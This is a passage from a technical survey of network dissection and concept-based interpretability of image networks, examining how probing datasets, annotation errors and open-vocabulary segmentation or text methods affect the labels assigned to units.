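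A researcher using a single source could not have told from the results that these units' labels depend on the source. With only the ADE20K photographs, unit 257 is labeled a tent detector, with a score just above the cutoff. With the Pascal photographs, it is labeled "bus" with an IoU of 0.279, higher than the scores of many published detectors. Even a high score does not rule out the problem, since unit 446 reaches 0.193 for "pool table" and still gets a different label with Pascal.

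#### Whether the units have several meanings

Some units respond to more than one kind of thing, so unit 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, even though each set of photographs revealed only one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by also scoring each unit on each set of photographs for the concept found with the other set. If unit 239 responded strongly to both, "horse" should also score well on the ADE20K photographs. It scored 0.011 there, and "pool table" scored 0.0 on the Pascal photographs. Only seven of the 69 units in the appendix scored above 0.04 for both concepts on the same set of photographs. The researchers concluded that units responding to multiple concepts do not explain the disagreement.

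The scores do not support so strong a conclusion, partly because Pascal and ADE20K use different names for some of the same things. For 25 of the 69 units, the Pascal label is "bus", "train", "airplane" or "tvmonitor", and the appendix gives every one of these a score of 0.0 on the ADE20K photographs. The ADE20K results use names such as "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane", so a score of zero for "bus" may mean only that the ADE20K labels do not contain that word.

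The appendix omits the scores for the matching names, but they cannot be higher than the winning ADE20K score. "Autobus" scored at most 0.042 for unit 257, so that unit is not a strong bus detector even after accounting for the renaming. For unit 446, the upper limit is 0.193, so that unit could still match a screen well.

A unit's score can also be low because the concept is rare in the dataset. If horses are about as rare in ADE20K as dogs, a unit that responds equally to horses and pool tables would still score close to zero for "horse" on those photographs. That score would be weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to horses. Running the network on a hundred new pictures of horses and a hundred of pool tables would be a more direct test.

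#### A pattern without a word

Both labels can also stand in for a visual pattern that the vocabulary doesn't name. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, list units in AlexNet's conv5 that match several concepts well. Unit 248 matches "labyrinth" (0.28), "swirly" (0.18), "bicycle" (0.18), "steering wheel" (0.15) and "paisley" (0.15). They describe one unit, apparently this one, as responding to circular, swirly patterns with no obvious name among the concepts.

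Such a unit could be labeled a bicycle detector on Pascal photographs, a labyrinth detector on ADE20K photographs and a "swirly" detector on texture photographs. All three labels would fit its activity, but none would describe it well. Unit 32 in the same layer matches "swimming pool" (0.31), "aquarium" (0.26) and "pool table" (0.26), so its label would also depend on which of these the photographs show. These scores are calculated only on images that contain the concept, so the 0.04 cutoff does not apply to them.

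When two sources label a unit differently, that is a reason to look at the unit again, but it doesn't prove that either label is wrong. The aim is to find what a bus and a tent, or a pool table and a screen, have in common in the regions where the unit is active.

### Concepts as directions and as explanations

The choice of photographs also affects methods that don't label single units. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. To find the direction for "sofa", researchers train a linear classifier on the layer's activations to separate images with a sofa from images without one. The classifier's weights, one per activation value, form the concept vector.

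Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for 32 concepts that occur in more than 1% of the images, once from ADE20K and once from Pascal. They compared the two vectors for each concept using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The 32 values listed in the appendix average 0.087, although the main text gives 0.078. The highest values are 0.267 for "ceiling" and 0.253 for "person", while the value for "sofa" is −0.009.

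Poor classifiers do not seem to be the cause. The vectors' average area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, was 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal. Both "sofa" vectors scored above 90% but pointed in unrelated directions.

Low similarity alone doesn't show that the network represents an ADE20K sofa differently from a Pascal sofa. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups of images, and which one a classifier learns from limited data depends partly on chance. The missing baseline is the similarity between two vectors for the same concept learned from separate halves of one dataset. If that similarity were also close to zero, the low values would reflect the method's instability and would be weak evidence of differences between the datasets' photographs.

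Explanations of the network's predictions also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the concepts in a photograph. For the prediction "hockey arena", the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts only with Pascal. Dogs are 24 times as common in the Pascal photographs, so there are many more chances for dogs and fields to appear together by coincidence.

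#### Concepts that are hard to learn

An explanation such as "the network recognizes bathrooms by their toilets" assumes that the network can recognize toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how reasonable this assumption is for Broden's concepts. They extracted features from the images with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on those features for each concept. They measured each classifier's average precision, a score for how well it ranks images with the concept above the others, and normalized the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared.

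The median learnability score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts used to explain it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). The gap between medians was larger for CUB, a dataset of bird species with annotated attributes, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

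The comparison favors scenes over concepts. Places365 has thousands of training photographs per scene, while a Broden concept may have only a dozen examples. The classifier also has to detect a concept from a summary of the whole image, which is difficult when the concept is a faucet that fills 1% of the image. A network trained on thousands of bathroom photographs may have learned more about faucets than this test can show.

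Learnability is less of a problem for unit labels than for explanations of predictions. IoU directly measures whether a unit's activity falls on toilets, whereas a linear explanation can include "toilet" only because toilets and the prediction "bathroom" occur together. A very low learnability score is still a useful warning when labeling units, because it often means the concept has few examples, covers little of each image or has unreliable annotations.

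People also recognize a smaller share of the concepts in a photograph when they have more concepts to check. In a study with 125 participants, they recognized 72% of the concepts present when checking 8 concepts and 57% when checking 32. Most participants preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

### Several sources behind one label

Researchers who use all of Broden don't have to choose between ADE20K and Pascal, but the mix of source datasets varies by concept. "Striped" is an extreme case, because all its examples are texture photographs.

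In most texture photographs, the pattern fills the frame, so a texture label describes how a unit behaves in close-ups of surfaces. The label doesn't show whether the same unit responds to a striped shirt in a crowded street, but researchers could test that with a few dozen photographs of striped shirts.

Most close-ups also have no horizon and no separate objects, and fine detail covers the whole picture. The 47 adjectives do not capture these shared features. A unit that responds to any dense, regular detail would be active in many close-ups and would be labeled with whichever texture fits slightly better than the others. Unit 15 in Fong and Vedaldi's list looks like an example. It matches "polka-dotted" (0.47), "honeycombed" (0.42), "dotted" (0.37), "chequered" (0.32), "perforated" (0.25) and "studded" (0.20).

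Material labels are similarly restricted because they come from OpenSurfaces, which mostly shows interiors. A unit labeled "wood" got that label by responding to floors and furniture, so the label isn't evidence of how it responds to tree trunks.

#### "Bottle" and "chair"

Most object labels come from a single photograph collection or from two that Broden merged. When Fong and Vedaldi learned combinations of AlexNet units for the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, the scores for "bottle" and "chair" were low. They attribute this to Broden's images of bottles and chairs coming from more than one dataset. For both concepts, the score was highest with a single unit and fell when they added more, which they take as a sign that the weights overfit.

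The explanation is plausible. PASCAL VOC's photographs center on 20 kinds of object, and many show one of them prominently. ADE20K's photographs were selected to cover 900 kinds of scene, so a bottle in them is more likely to be a small item on a shelf. Weights that fit large bottles may work poorly on small ones. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, the vectors learned from the two sources had a similarity of only 0.035 for "bottle" and 0.034 for "chair".

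But the mixture cannot be the whole explanation. "Sofa" also occurs in both sources, and its two vectors were even less alike, yet Fong and Vedaldi report that its score improved as they added units. Object size may matter as much as source, since most of the concepts for which combining units did not help were small objects. Scoring bottles separately by source and by size would distinguish the two explanations, but the supplement does not include that breakdown.

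#### Different pictures of the same scene

Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at random photographs of the same kind of scene from each source. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K's show the whole room. People appear in Pascal's tree farm photographs but not in ADE20K's.

This difference in framing can change a unit's label even when the vocabulary is the same. A unit that responds to the soft folds of bedding will overlap with "cat" or "person" in the Pascal photographs, because cats and people are lying on the bedding. In ADE20K, the same unit can match "bed" or "cushion" more closely. The label "cat" would then reflect how Pascal's photographers framed their pictures as much as what the unit responds to.

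Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a probing dataset matches the training images by resetting only the network's last layer and retraining it on the probing images to reproduce the network's original predictions. If the probing images are similar to the training images, the retrained layer should come close to the original. Its predictions matched the original ones for 75.7% of the ADE20K images and 63.7% of the Pascal images. In a similar test on a bird classifier, with CUB images for both training and probing, the figure was 89.3%.

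The ranking makes sense for a network trained on Places365, since some of ADE20K's photographs come from the Places collection. But ADE20K also has almost twice as many images as Pascal, and a layer with 365 outputs needs many examples, so part of the 12-point difference may come from dataset size. Repeating the test with equal numbers of images would remove this advantage.

The test needs no concept labels, so a researcher can use it to compare candidate datasets before paying anyone to annotate them. A good result shows that the images are varied enough to tell the network's output classes apart. It doesn't guarantee good unit labels, because the images may still contain few examples of a particular object.

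### Missing and wrong annotations

#### ADE20K compared with itself

ADE20K supplies more of Broden's object and part labels than any other source, so its consistency matters most. When its annotator outlined 61 images again after six months, Zhou and colleagues found that 82.4% of the pixels, on average, got the same label in both rounds. The remaining pixels fall into three groups of similar size:

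| Type of difference | Average share of pixels | Median share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines drawn differently | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Different name for the same thing | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Object missing in one round | 5.9% | 2.6% |

The medians are more informative than the averages. In at least half of the images, naming differences affected no more than 0.3% of the pixels, so a few images with large ambiguous areas must account for most of the average. In one of them, the annotator called the same area "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. The annotator therefore names ordinary objects fairly consistently but can name large background areas differently from one photograph to the next.

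If two annotations agree on 82.4% of the pixels, their pooled intersection is 0.824 and their pooled union is about 2 − 0.824 = 1.176, which gives an IoU of roughly 0.70. Network dissection reports far lower scores for units. For large, common classes, inconsistent annotation is therefore unlikely to explain why a unit scores 0.03.

Concepts that cover only a few pixels per image could be labeled much less consistently than the 82.4% suggests. Small objects contribute little to the pixel totals, and Zhou and colleagues mention them as an example of what the annotator missed.

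The result would have been worse with other annotators. On the 20 images that the two outside annotators also outlined, their labels differed from the expert's for 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. By the same calculation, the closer of the two would have an IoU of about 0.26 with the expert. Using one annotator keeps the labels consistent, but then the comparison cannot reveal mistakes that this person makes every time.

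#### Parts that nobody outlined

Zhou and colleagues report that all ADE20K images have full object annotations, but only the 2,000 validation images have full part annotations. Some parts in the 20,210 training images have no outlines. Broden includes ADE20K photographs from both groups, so about nine in ten of them may have unmarked knobs, legs or handles.

These gaps lower the score of a part unit, as in the shop-window example, and the category rule does not correct for them. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the unit's score on ADE20K's validation images alone. If a knob unit's score rises from 0.03 to 0.06, gaps in the training annotations are a likely cause of the difference. The 2,000 validation images may contain too few examples of rare parts for the comparison to be informative.

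#### Searching for errors automatically

Two projects have used trained models to look for annotation errors. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) flags regions where a segmentation model's prediction conflicts with the annotation. Its collages of errors from PASCAL VOC and ADE20K include objects that the annotator overlooked and objects with the wrong label.

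*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) adds errors to annotations and trains a detector to find them. The detector flagged 377 possible errors in ADE20K, and manual review confirmed 21 of them (5.6%). The paper describes PASCAL VOC as well labeled from the start.

The number 21 doesn't give an error rate for ADE20K, since the reviewers checked only what the detector proposed and found the dataset hard to judge because of its 150 classes. Broden uses many more than 150 of ADE20K's classes, including rare ones that a segmentation model would have trouble learning. An automatic search is therefore least reliable for the concepts with the fewest examples, where a single error has the largest effect on a unit's score.

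#### The 27 concepts with wrong labels

The most serious report of errors concerns a repackaged version of Broden that replaces the pixel masks with sets of cropped images. Each concept has positive examples that should show it and negative examples that should not. *Hide and Seek* removes 27 of the 170 concepts, about one in six, as wrongly annotated.

The researchers found the annotation errors by accident. Early experiments had given inconsistent results, so they wanted to know which concepts SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, failed to recognize. For each concept, they tested whether SigLIP's vector for the word separated the positive images from the negative ones. When they looked through the concepts with the worst separation, they often found that the cause was mislabeled images, which were marked as positive but did not show the concept.

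Many of the 27 names refer to small things, such as "eyebrow", "beak", "knob", "faucet" and "candlestick", and "can" and "mouse" are ambiguous. But the list also includes "bedroom", "bathroom", "dining room" and "street", which are among the easiest scenes to recognize. A careful annotator would be unlikely to mislabel these often enough to make the whole concept unreliable.

The scene names suggest that repackaging caused much of the damage. A crop from a bedroom photograph may show only a curtain, yet keep the label "bedroom". A crop around a faucet may miss it or enlarge a few blurred pixels. The original Broden avoids both problems because it keeps the whole photograph along with the faucet's mask. *Hide and Seek* does not test the original dataset, so the link to repackaging is an inference.

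The repackaged version probably also has more bad concepts than the 27 identified. Manual inspection covered the concepts on which SigLIP did worst, so it could have missed a concept that SigLIP separated well even with a quarter of its images mislabeled. But the paper gives no cutoff for how many wrong images make a concept wrong, and a different reviewer might have kept some of the 27.

Anyone using the repackaged version should remove these concepts. For the original Broden, the list is a reasonable guide to which concepts to inspect first.

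### A procedure for checking the dataset

The checks below start with the images, because there is little point in correcting annotations on photographs that don't suit the network.

1. Choose images that resemble the network's training images. For a network trained on scenes, ADE20K is a better starting point than Pascal, whereas running a bird classifier on ADE20K's rooms and streets is a clear mismatch. If several datasets seem suitable, retrain the last layer on an equal number of images from each and compare how well it reproduces the original predictions.
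2. Look up the base rate of every concept that matters to the question. Multiply it by the average share of an image that the concept fills. If the result is below 0.02%, no unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can get that label, so collect more examples before concluding that the network has no such detector.
3. Label the units with two sources separately. Match the names first, so that "autobus" and "bus" do not count as a disagreement. For each unit with two different labels, score both concepts on both sets of photographs, and check that each set has enough examples of both.
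4. Inspect a sample of masks for each concept that labels at least one unit. For the conv3 layer with 38 different labels, 20 images per concept make 760 images, which takes about an hour at five seconds each. Finding no errors among 20 random images still leaves room for an error rate of up to about 14%, so a label that an important conclusion depends on deserves a larger sample.
5. For an unlabeled unit, inspect the concept that best fits a person's description of it, even though that concept didn't win. Bad masks can hide a detector as well as create a false one, and checking only the winning concepts would miss this.
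6. Remove the concepts with unreliable masks and score all units again. Some units will take their second-best label and others will lose their label, so publish the list of removed concepts with the results.

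## Adding words with segmentation models and free text

A segmentation model outlines the things in a photograph automatically, so researchers can use one to get masks for images that nobody has annotated. A network trained on Broden's annotations adds no new words because it can outline only the concepts in its training data, but an open-vocabulary model outlines whatever the user types. Other methods skip masks and directly match text to the images that activate a unit.

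### Broden+ and the network trained on it

In *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained one network to recognize scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures in the same photograph. They started from Broden because no single dataset had all these labels. Many of Broden's classes have too few examples for a segmentation network to learn, so they changed the dataset and called the result Broden+.

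| Category | Classes in Broden | Classes in Broden+ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 365 | mapped to the scene classes of Places |
| Object | 584 | 335 | at least 50 images and 50,000 pixels per class |
| Part | 234 | 152 | at least 20 images per class |
| Material | 32 | 26 | similar materials merged, at least 50 images per class |
| Texture | 47 | 47 | none |
| Color | 11 | 0 | left out |

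Counted this way, Broden+ has 925 classes, about a third fewer than Broden's 1,376. Xiao and colleagues also removed objects and parts that were inconsistent with each other, and merged materials such as stone and concrete. Broden+ has 57,095 images, about 6,000 fewer than Broden, and nearly all the missing images come from OpenSurfaces.

The network, called UPerNet, fills in many of the labels that individual Broden sources lack. Each training step uses images from one source and updates only the layers for which that source has labels. After training, the network can predict every kind of label for any photograph. It can outline the lamp in an OpenSurfaces picture or mark the wood in an ADE20K bedroom, neither of which Broden labels.

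Textures benefit the most, because Broden labels them only for whole images, most of which are close-ups. Xiao and colleagues shrank these images to about 64 pixels and trained the network to predict the texture at every pixel, so in principle it can mark a striped shirt in a street photograph. They measured its texture accuracy only on whole-image labels, so the quality of its texture masks in ordinary scenes is unknown.

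### Machine-made masks in network dissection

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human masks with the output of a segmentation network. They labeled the units of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The vocabulary of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colors was larger than Broden's, even without scenes and textures, but it was still fixed in advance.

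The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts with an IoU of at least 0.04. This number is not directly comparable with the 2017 counts, because each unit's mask now contained the top 1% of its activations instead of the top 0.5%. At 1%, a concept can cover up to 25% of the pixels and still label a unit, up from 12.5%.

The main gain is that researchers can choose the images. Bau and colleagues used this freedom to label units in a generative adversarial network that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens. The network makes these pictures on demand, so they can't be annotated in advance. In one of its middle layers, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects.

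The drawback is that the segmentation network's mistakes now count as correct answers. Such mistakes were common at the time. The earlier segmentation networks that Xiao and colleagues list for comparison had mean IoUs between 22% and 41% with the annotators' masks. Random mistakes would mostly lower a unit's score, but mistakes that the unit shares can raise it. If the network marks a long white balloon as an airplane, and a unit also responds to the balloon, the unit's score for "airplane" goes up.

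Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in one check. Unit 150 had an IoU of 0.090 with the machine-made airplane masks. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, which people had labeled. A threshold on its peak activation alone separated airliners and warplanes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of check would work for any label that depends on machine-made masks, and needs only images sorted by class.

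### Letting the user choose the words

Open-vocabulary segmentation models remove the limit on words by comparing regions of an image with text. They place both in a shared space, where a region showing a cat lies close to the word "cat", so they can outline things for which they had no training masks. La Rosa and Gilpin built a labeling procedure on such a model, CAT-Seg:

1. The user lists concepts and divides them into subsets, such as objects, parts and colors.
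2. CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to the best-fitting concept in each subset. One pixel can therefore be both "wing" and "blue".
3. A beam search combines the masks into formulas of up to three concepts and returns the one with the highest IoU for each of five ranges of the unit's activation.
4. The user inspects the result, adds or removes words if necessary, and runs the search again.

CAT-Seg took 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card to make the masks for a typical dataset, whereas outlining one average Broden object by hand would take about eleven hours.

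To see what is lost without human masks, La Rosa and Gilpin labeled the 512 units of a scene-recognition ResNet-18 on ADE20K's validation photographs using three sets of masks. One set came from the human annotators, one from a model limited to the classes of the COCO dataset, and one from CAT-Seg. They gave CAT-Seg ADE20K's 150 class names, so its vocabulary matched the annotators'.

| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, COCO model | IoU, CAT-Seg | Concepts shared by the human and CAT-Seg formulas |
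|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

CAT-Seg's IoU is as high as the annotators', and slightly higher in the top range. But each column measures overlap with a different set of masks, so a higher IoU does not mean the masks are more accurate. A unit's own mask is a coarse blob, and a loose outline can fit it better than a precise one.

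In the highest range, which is the closest to what network dissection labels, the two sets of formulas share only 56% of their concepts. A unit can thus get different names from two vocabularies with the same words and nearly the same IoU. The differences hardly matter in the lowest range, because the search there falls back on a default, such as "building" with one set of masks and "person" with the other.

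The choice of model also matters. Across the five open-vocabulary models La Rosa and Gilpin tried, the mean IoU in the highest range varied from 0.064 to 0.082. They consider these results comparable, and individual units differ much more.

### Where the two sets of labels disagree

Some disagreements are between near-synonyms. One unit gets the label "CD player" from the annotators' masks and "video player" from CAT-Seg's, and both probably refer to the same kind of box. Other disagreements come from the segmentation model's errors, usually called hallucinations. For example, CAT-Seg often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines, a mistake that is easy to see in the images.

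To sort the cases, La Rosa and Gilpin first looked in WordNet for a broader word that covered both labels. For the rest, they counted how often the two concepts appeared together in the images that fit the explanation.

| Relation between the two labels | Share of concepts |
|---|---|
| a broader WordNet term covers both | 4% |
| appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| appear together in more than 50% | 17% |
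| appear together less often or never | 19% |

La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the top two rows, 12% in total, to granularity. That figure may be too high, because only one of their two examples, "mountain" and "hill", is a difference in granularity. The other, "traffic light" and "road", pairs different things that tend to be in the same picture. Either way, most of the disagreement has another cause. They trace the bottom two rows to the concept list, which has no words for many of the patterns that units respond to, so each set of masks leads to a different substitute word.

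Hallucinations become more likely when the list is short, because CAT-Seg has to give every pixel one of the listed concepts. If "lamp" is missing, a lamp in a picture will be labeled as something else, and the wrong mask then counts against that concept. Results on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 object classes, fit this explanation. For 50 units of the same ResNet-18, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.077 with human masks but 0.051 with CAT-Seg's. The units were active on 10.6% of the pixels that the human formulas marked and only 5.8% of those that CAT-Seg's marked, as one would expect if the model had labeled everything in the photographs with those 20 classes.

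Generic entries such as "background" and "other" can cover pixels that fit no other entry, though how well they work depends on how the model was trained. A very long list would be more thorough, but memory limits its length because the model computes a value for every word at every pixel. With 10,000 words, an image 512 pixels square takes about 10 GB.

A list can also be inconsistent. If "animal" and "cat" are in the same subset, the model can give each cat only one of the two labels, and which one it gives depends on its training data. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend separate subsets for different levels of detail.

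### Pool tables in a bird classifier

Open vocabularies are most useful for specialized networks, for which annotated masks seldom exist. La Rosa and Gilpin labeled the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CUB to identify bird species. When they used ADE20K's photographs and human masks, the best-matching concepts in the highest range included "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22).

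An IoU of 0.328 is excellent by the usual standards, and the overlap is real. But CUB contains no pool tables, so the label doesn't explain how the unit helps tell birds apart. La Rosa and Gilpin call such matches hallucinations of the bird network. A high IoU doesn't rule them out, because the problem is the choice of photographs.

They then switched to CUB's own photographs and a list of bird terms: species, colors, shapes, parts, and combinations such as "blue bird's wing". With these terms, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the ADE20K labels. The model limited to COCO's classes reached 0.029, because its closest word for most units was "bird". On average, its formulas covered 67% of a unit's active pixels, but the unit was active on only 3% of the pixels the formulas marked.

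The bird terms came from the categories that CUB's annotators had used, so people had already decided which features of a bird to name. A researcher studying a network trained on satellite images of crops might have to write that list from scratch. The wording also needed several rounds of adjustment; for example, "bird's wing" produced better masks than "wing".

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people to rate the labels, and excluded three who had finished suspiciously fast. Participants rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of a label's concepts appeared in the active regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and were useful for the network's task (relevance).

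| Labels for the bird classifier | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K photographs, human masks | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| CUB photographs, COCO model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| CUB photographs, CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The large difference is in relevance, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a label made of bird terms will seem relevant to bird recognition whether or not it fits the unit. Alignment is closer to a measure of whether the label is right, and there the open vocabulary scored about the same as ADE20K and lower than the uninformative "bird". Each average also covers only about seven units, because the 60 questions per network were split among three scores and three methods. No two methods labeled the same unit.

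### Adding "shop window"

The same procedure can correct a single label. One unit in the scene-recognition network had the label "trade name, brand name", with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin looked at its active regions, they saw shops and shop windows, which ADE20K's 150 classes do not include. They added the missing words, redrew the masks with CAT-Seg, and ran the search again. The new formula contained the added concepts and had a higher IoU.

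The user edits only the list of words, and the search still selects the one that fits best. Someone who wrongly believed that the unit responded to bicycles could add "bicycle" without changing the label. This only partly guards against wrong guesses, because the user chose the word after looking at the same images later used to score it. With enough attempts, some word will raise the IoU by chance. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends using separate images to find a label and to evaluate it, and an added word should pass that test before it replaces the old label.

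Adding a word can also change labels elsewhere, because it gives the model another option at every pixel in the subset and so can shift the masks of unrelated concepts. In La Rosa and Gilpin's experiments, the effect was mostly limited to the concepts after AND NOT. They expect larger shifts when the new words fill a serious gap.

In this case, the full Broden would have been enough, since it includes "shop window". The unit lacked a good label because the experiment used a list of 150 words.

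### Labels from free text

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect need no concept masks at all, but they produce their labels in different ways.

MILAN uses a model that writes captions. It takes the images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, and looks for the phrase d that maximizes

log P(d | regions) − λ log P(d)

The left-hand term is high for phrases that describe the regions well. The other term penalizes phrases that are common everywhere, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, a vague caption that suits almost any picture would often score highest.

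CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how similar an image and a text are. CLIP-Dissect scores every probing image against each word on a list, then picks the word whose high scores fall on the images that activate the unit. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) gave it a list of the 20,000 most common English words plus the class names of the network's training data. The method can only pick from the list, so a list of single words misses concepts that take a phrase to describe.

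#### What averaging over positions hides

CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, so it needs one number per image instead of a map. The usual choice is the average over all positions. Suppose a unit has a 7 by 7 map. In one picture, its value is 49 at the position of a lamp and 0 at the other 48 positions. In another, its value is 1 everywhere. Both maps average 1, so the average doesn't show that the unit responded only at the lamp in the first picture.

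Without position information, a lamp unit can be labeled with a word for something that often appears next to lamps, as it could be if Broden had listed only the objects in each photograph. MILAN keeps more of this information because its captions describe the active regions. But it uses only the images that activate the unit most, and doesn't count the lamps that the unit missed.

#### Testing a phrase with generated pictures

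Free-text labels are hard to check because no dataset has photographs for every phrase. Kopf and colleagues instead generate pictures of the phrase with Stable Diffusion XL. They run the network on these pictures and on control photographs, then calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The AUC is about 0.5 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one.

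They tested the procedure on output units, whose correct names are known. The correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Then they scored labels for 50 random units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. INVERT, the third method in the table, picks the concept with the best AUC from a labeled dataset.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
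|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN, the only one of the three that writes its own phrases, did little better than chance, partly because it produces descriptions that an image generator can hardly draw, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". If a unit does respond to white areas, the correct label would still get a low score. INVERT, by contrast, has an advantage because it chooses its labels by the same measure that the test uses.

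Every method's scores fell in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18, and MILAN's were close to chance. People also had trouble finding phrases for the first layer of AlexNet. Free text therefore helps least in early layers, which Broden's words also fit worst.

#### What a high score leaves open

CLIP-Dissect's scores are high, but AUC is a lenient measure. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, and a tenth of the control photographs show dogs. Generated pictures of dogs activate the unit more than the photographs without dogs do and tie with the photographs of dogs, so the label "dog" gets an AUC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The label "poodle" gets the same score even though it is too narrow, because generated pictures of poodles activate the unit just as much.

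*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests for this kind of weakness systematically. One test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, as if the concept were too narrow, and another adds extra labels, as if it were too broad. A reliable measure should give a clearly lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures pass: IoU, F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, a relative of AUC that is more sensitive to false alarms. AUC and the difference in mean activation, the two measures that Kopf and colleagues use, do not pass.

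The usual human evaluation has a similar flaw. The paper shows that raters who see only a unit's top images measure only recall, so they cannot penalize a phrase for being too broad. Bau and colleagues used this kind of evaluation in 2017 to compare human phrases with Broden labels, and CLIP-Dissect's developers used it to evaluate their own method. A free-text label with good ratings or a high AUC is therefore probably related to what the unit responds to, but it may be much too broad or too narrow.

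The same measures apply to the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has one value per input or position, so researchers can label and score it like a unit. A feature may be easier to name if it separates meanings that a single unit mixes, but the name still has to come from a word list or a text model.

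### Units that had no word in Broden

A fair test of these methods is whether they can name the units that could not be named using Broden. Most of these units are harder to name than the one for shop windows, because shop windows have a common name, a clear outline and an entry in Broden.

Open-vocabulary segmentation models are typically trained with fixed sentences such as "a photo of a ...", which suit objects better than patterns such as horizontal lines or vertical rails. La Rosa and Gilpin tried rewording the sentences and got worse masks. They conclude that some patterns will need better segmentation models. A captioning model can write "horizontal lines", but it may write "similar patterns" instead, and generated pictures are a poor way to find out which description is right.

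A single word can miss part of what a unit detects, as with the GoogLeNet unit for jets and white ellipsoids. CLIP-Dissect could well label this unit "airplane", as happened with Broden, because that word fits many of the unit's top images and no common word covers the rest. A user who has already noticed the ellipsoids can type "white ellipsoid" into an open-vocabulary model, but the model then only helps measure a concept the user found.

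The corner of a room has a simple name, but every pixel of it is also wall, floor or ceiling. In a subset with those words, CAT-Seg might never assign the label "corner of a room", so the phrase needs a subset of its own, with "other" as the alternative. Even then, CAT-Seg might still outline whole rooms instead of corners. Comparing its masks with manual outlines of 100 corners would show whether they are good enough to label a unit. At 79 seconds per corner, the manual outlines would take a little over two hours.

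## Counting labeled units and comparing networks

Researchers also compare whole networks by counting how many of their units get a label. Every label comes from Broden, so the count depends on Broden's word list as well as the network, and a difference in counts between two networks can come from either.

### Detectors and unique detectors

A layer's detectors are the units whose best IoU exceeds 0.04. Its unique detectors are the different concepts those units match, so two units with the same label count once. MIT CSAIL lists both for the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, where 102 of the 256 units pass the cutoff and match 64 concepts. Six units match "grass" and five match "tree". The 154 units that don't pass the cutoff, 60% of the layer, are unlabeled.

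The 64 concepts use 63 different words, because "skyscraper" counts once as an object and once as a scene. Another 16 units score just below the cutoff, with scores that round to 0.04. With a cutoff of 0.035, the same layer would have 118 detectors and 70 unique detectors.

Bau and colleagues measure how interpretable a layer is by its number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues prefer this count to the number of unique detectors per unit because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. The measurement also takes little compute. *UniMoCo* (2021), a paper on training image networks with few or no labels, reports that it takes under 1.5 hours for a ResNet-50 on one graphics card, with no retraining.

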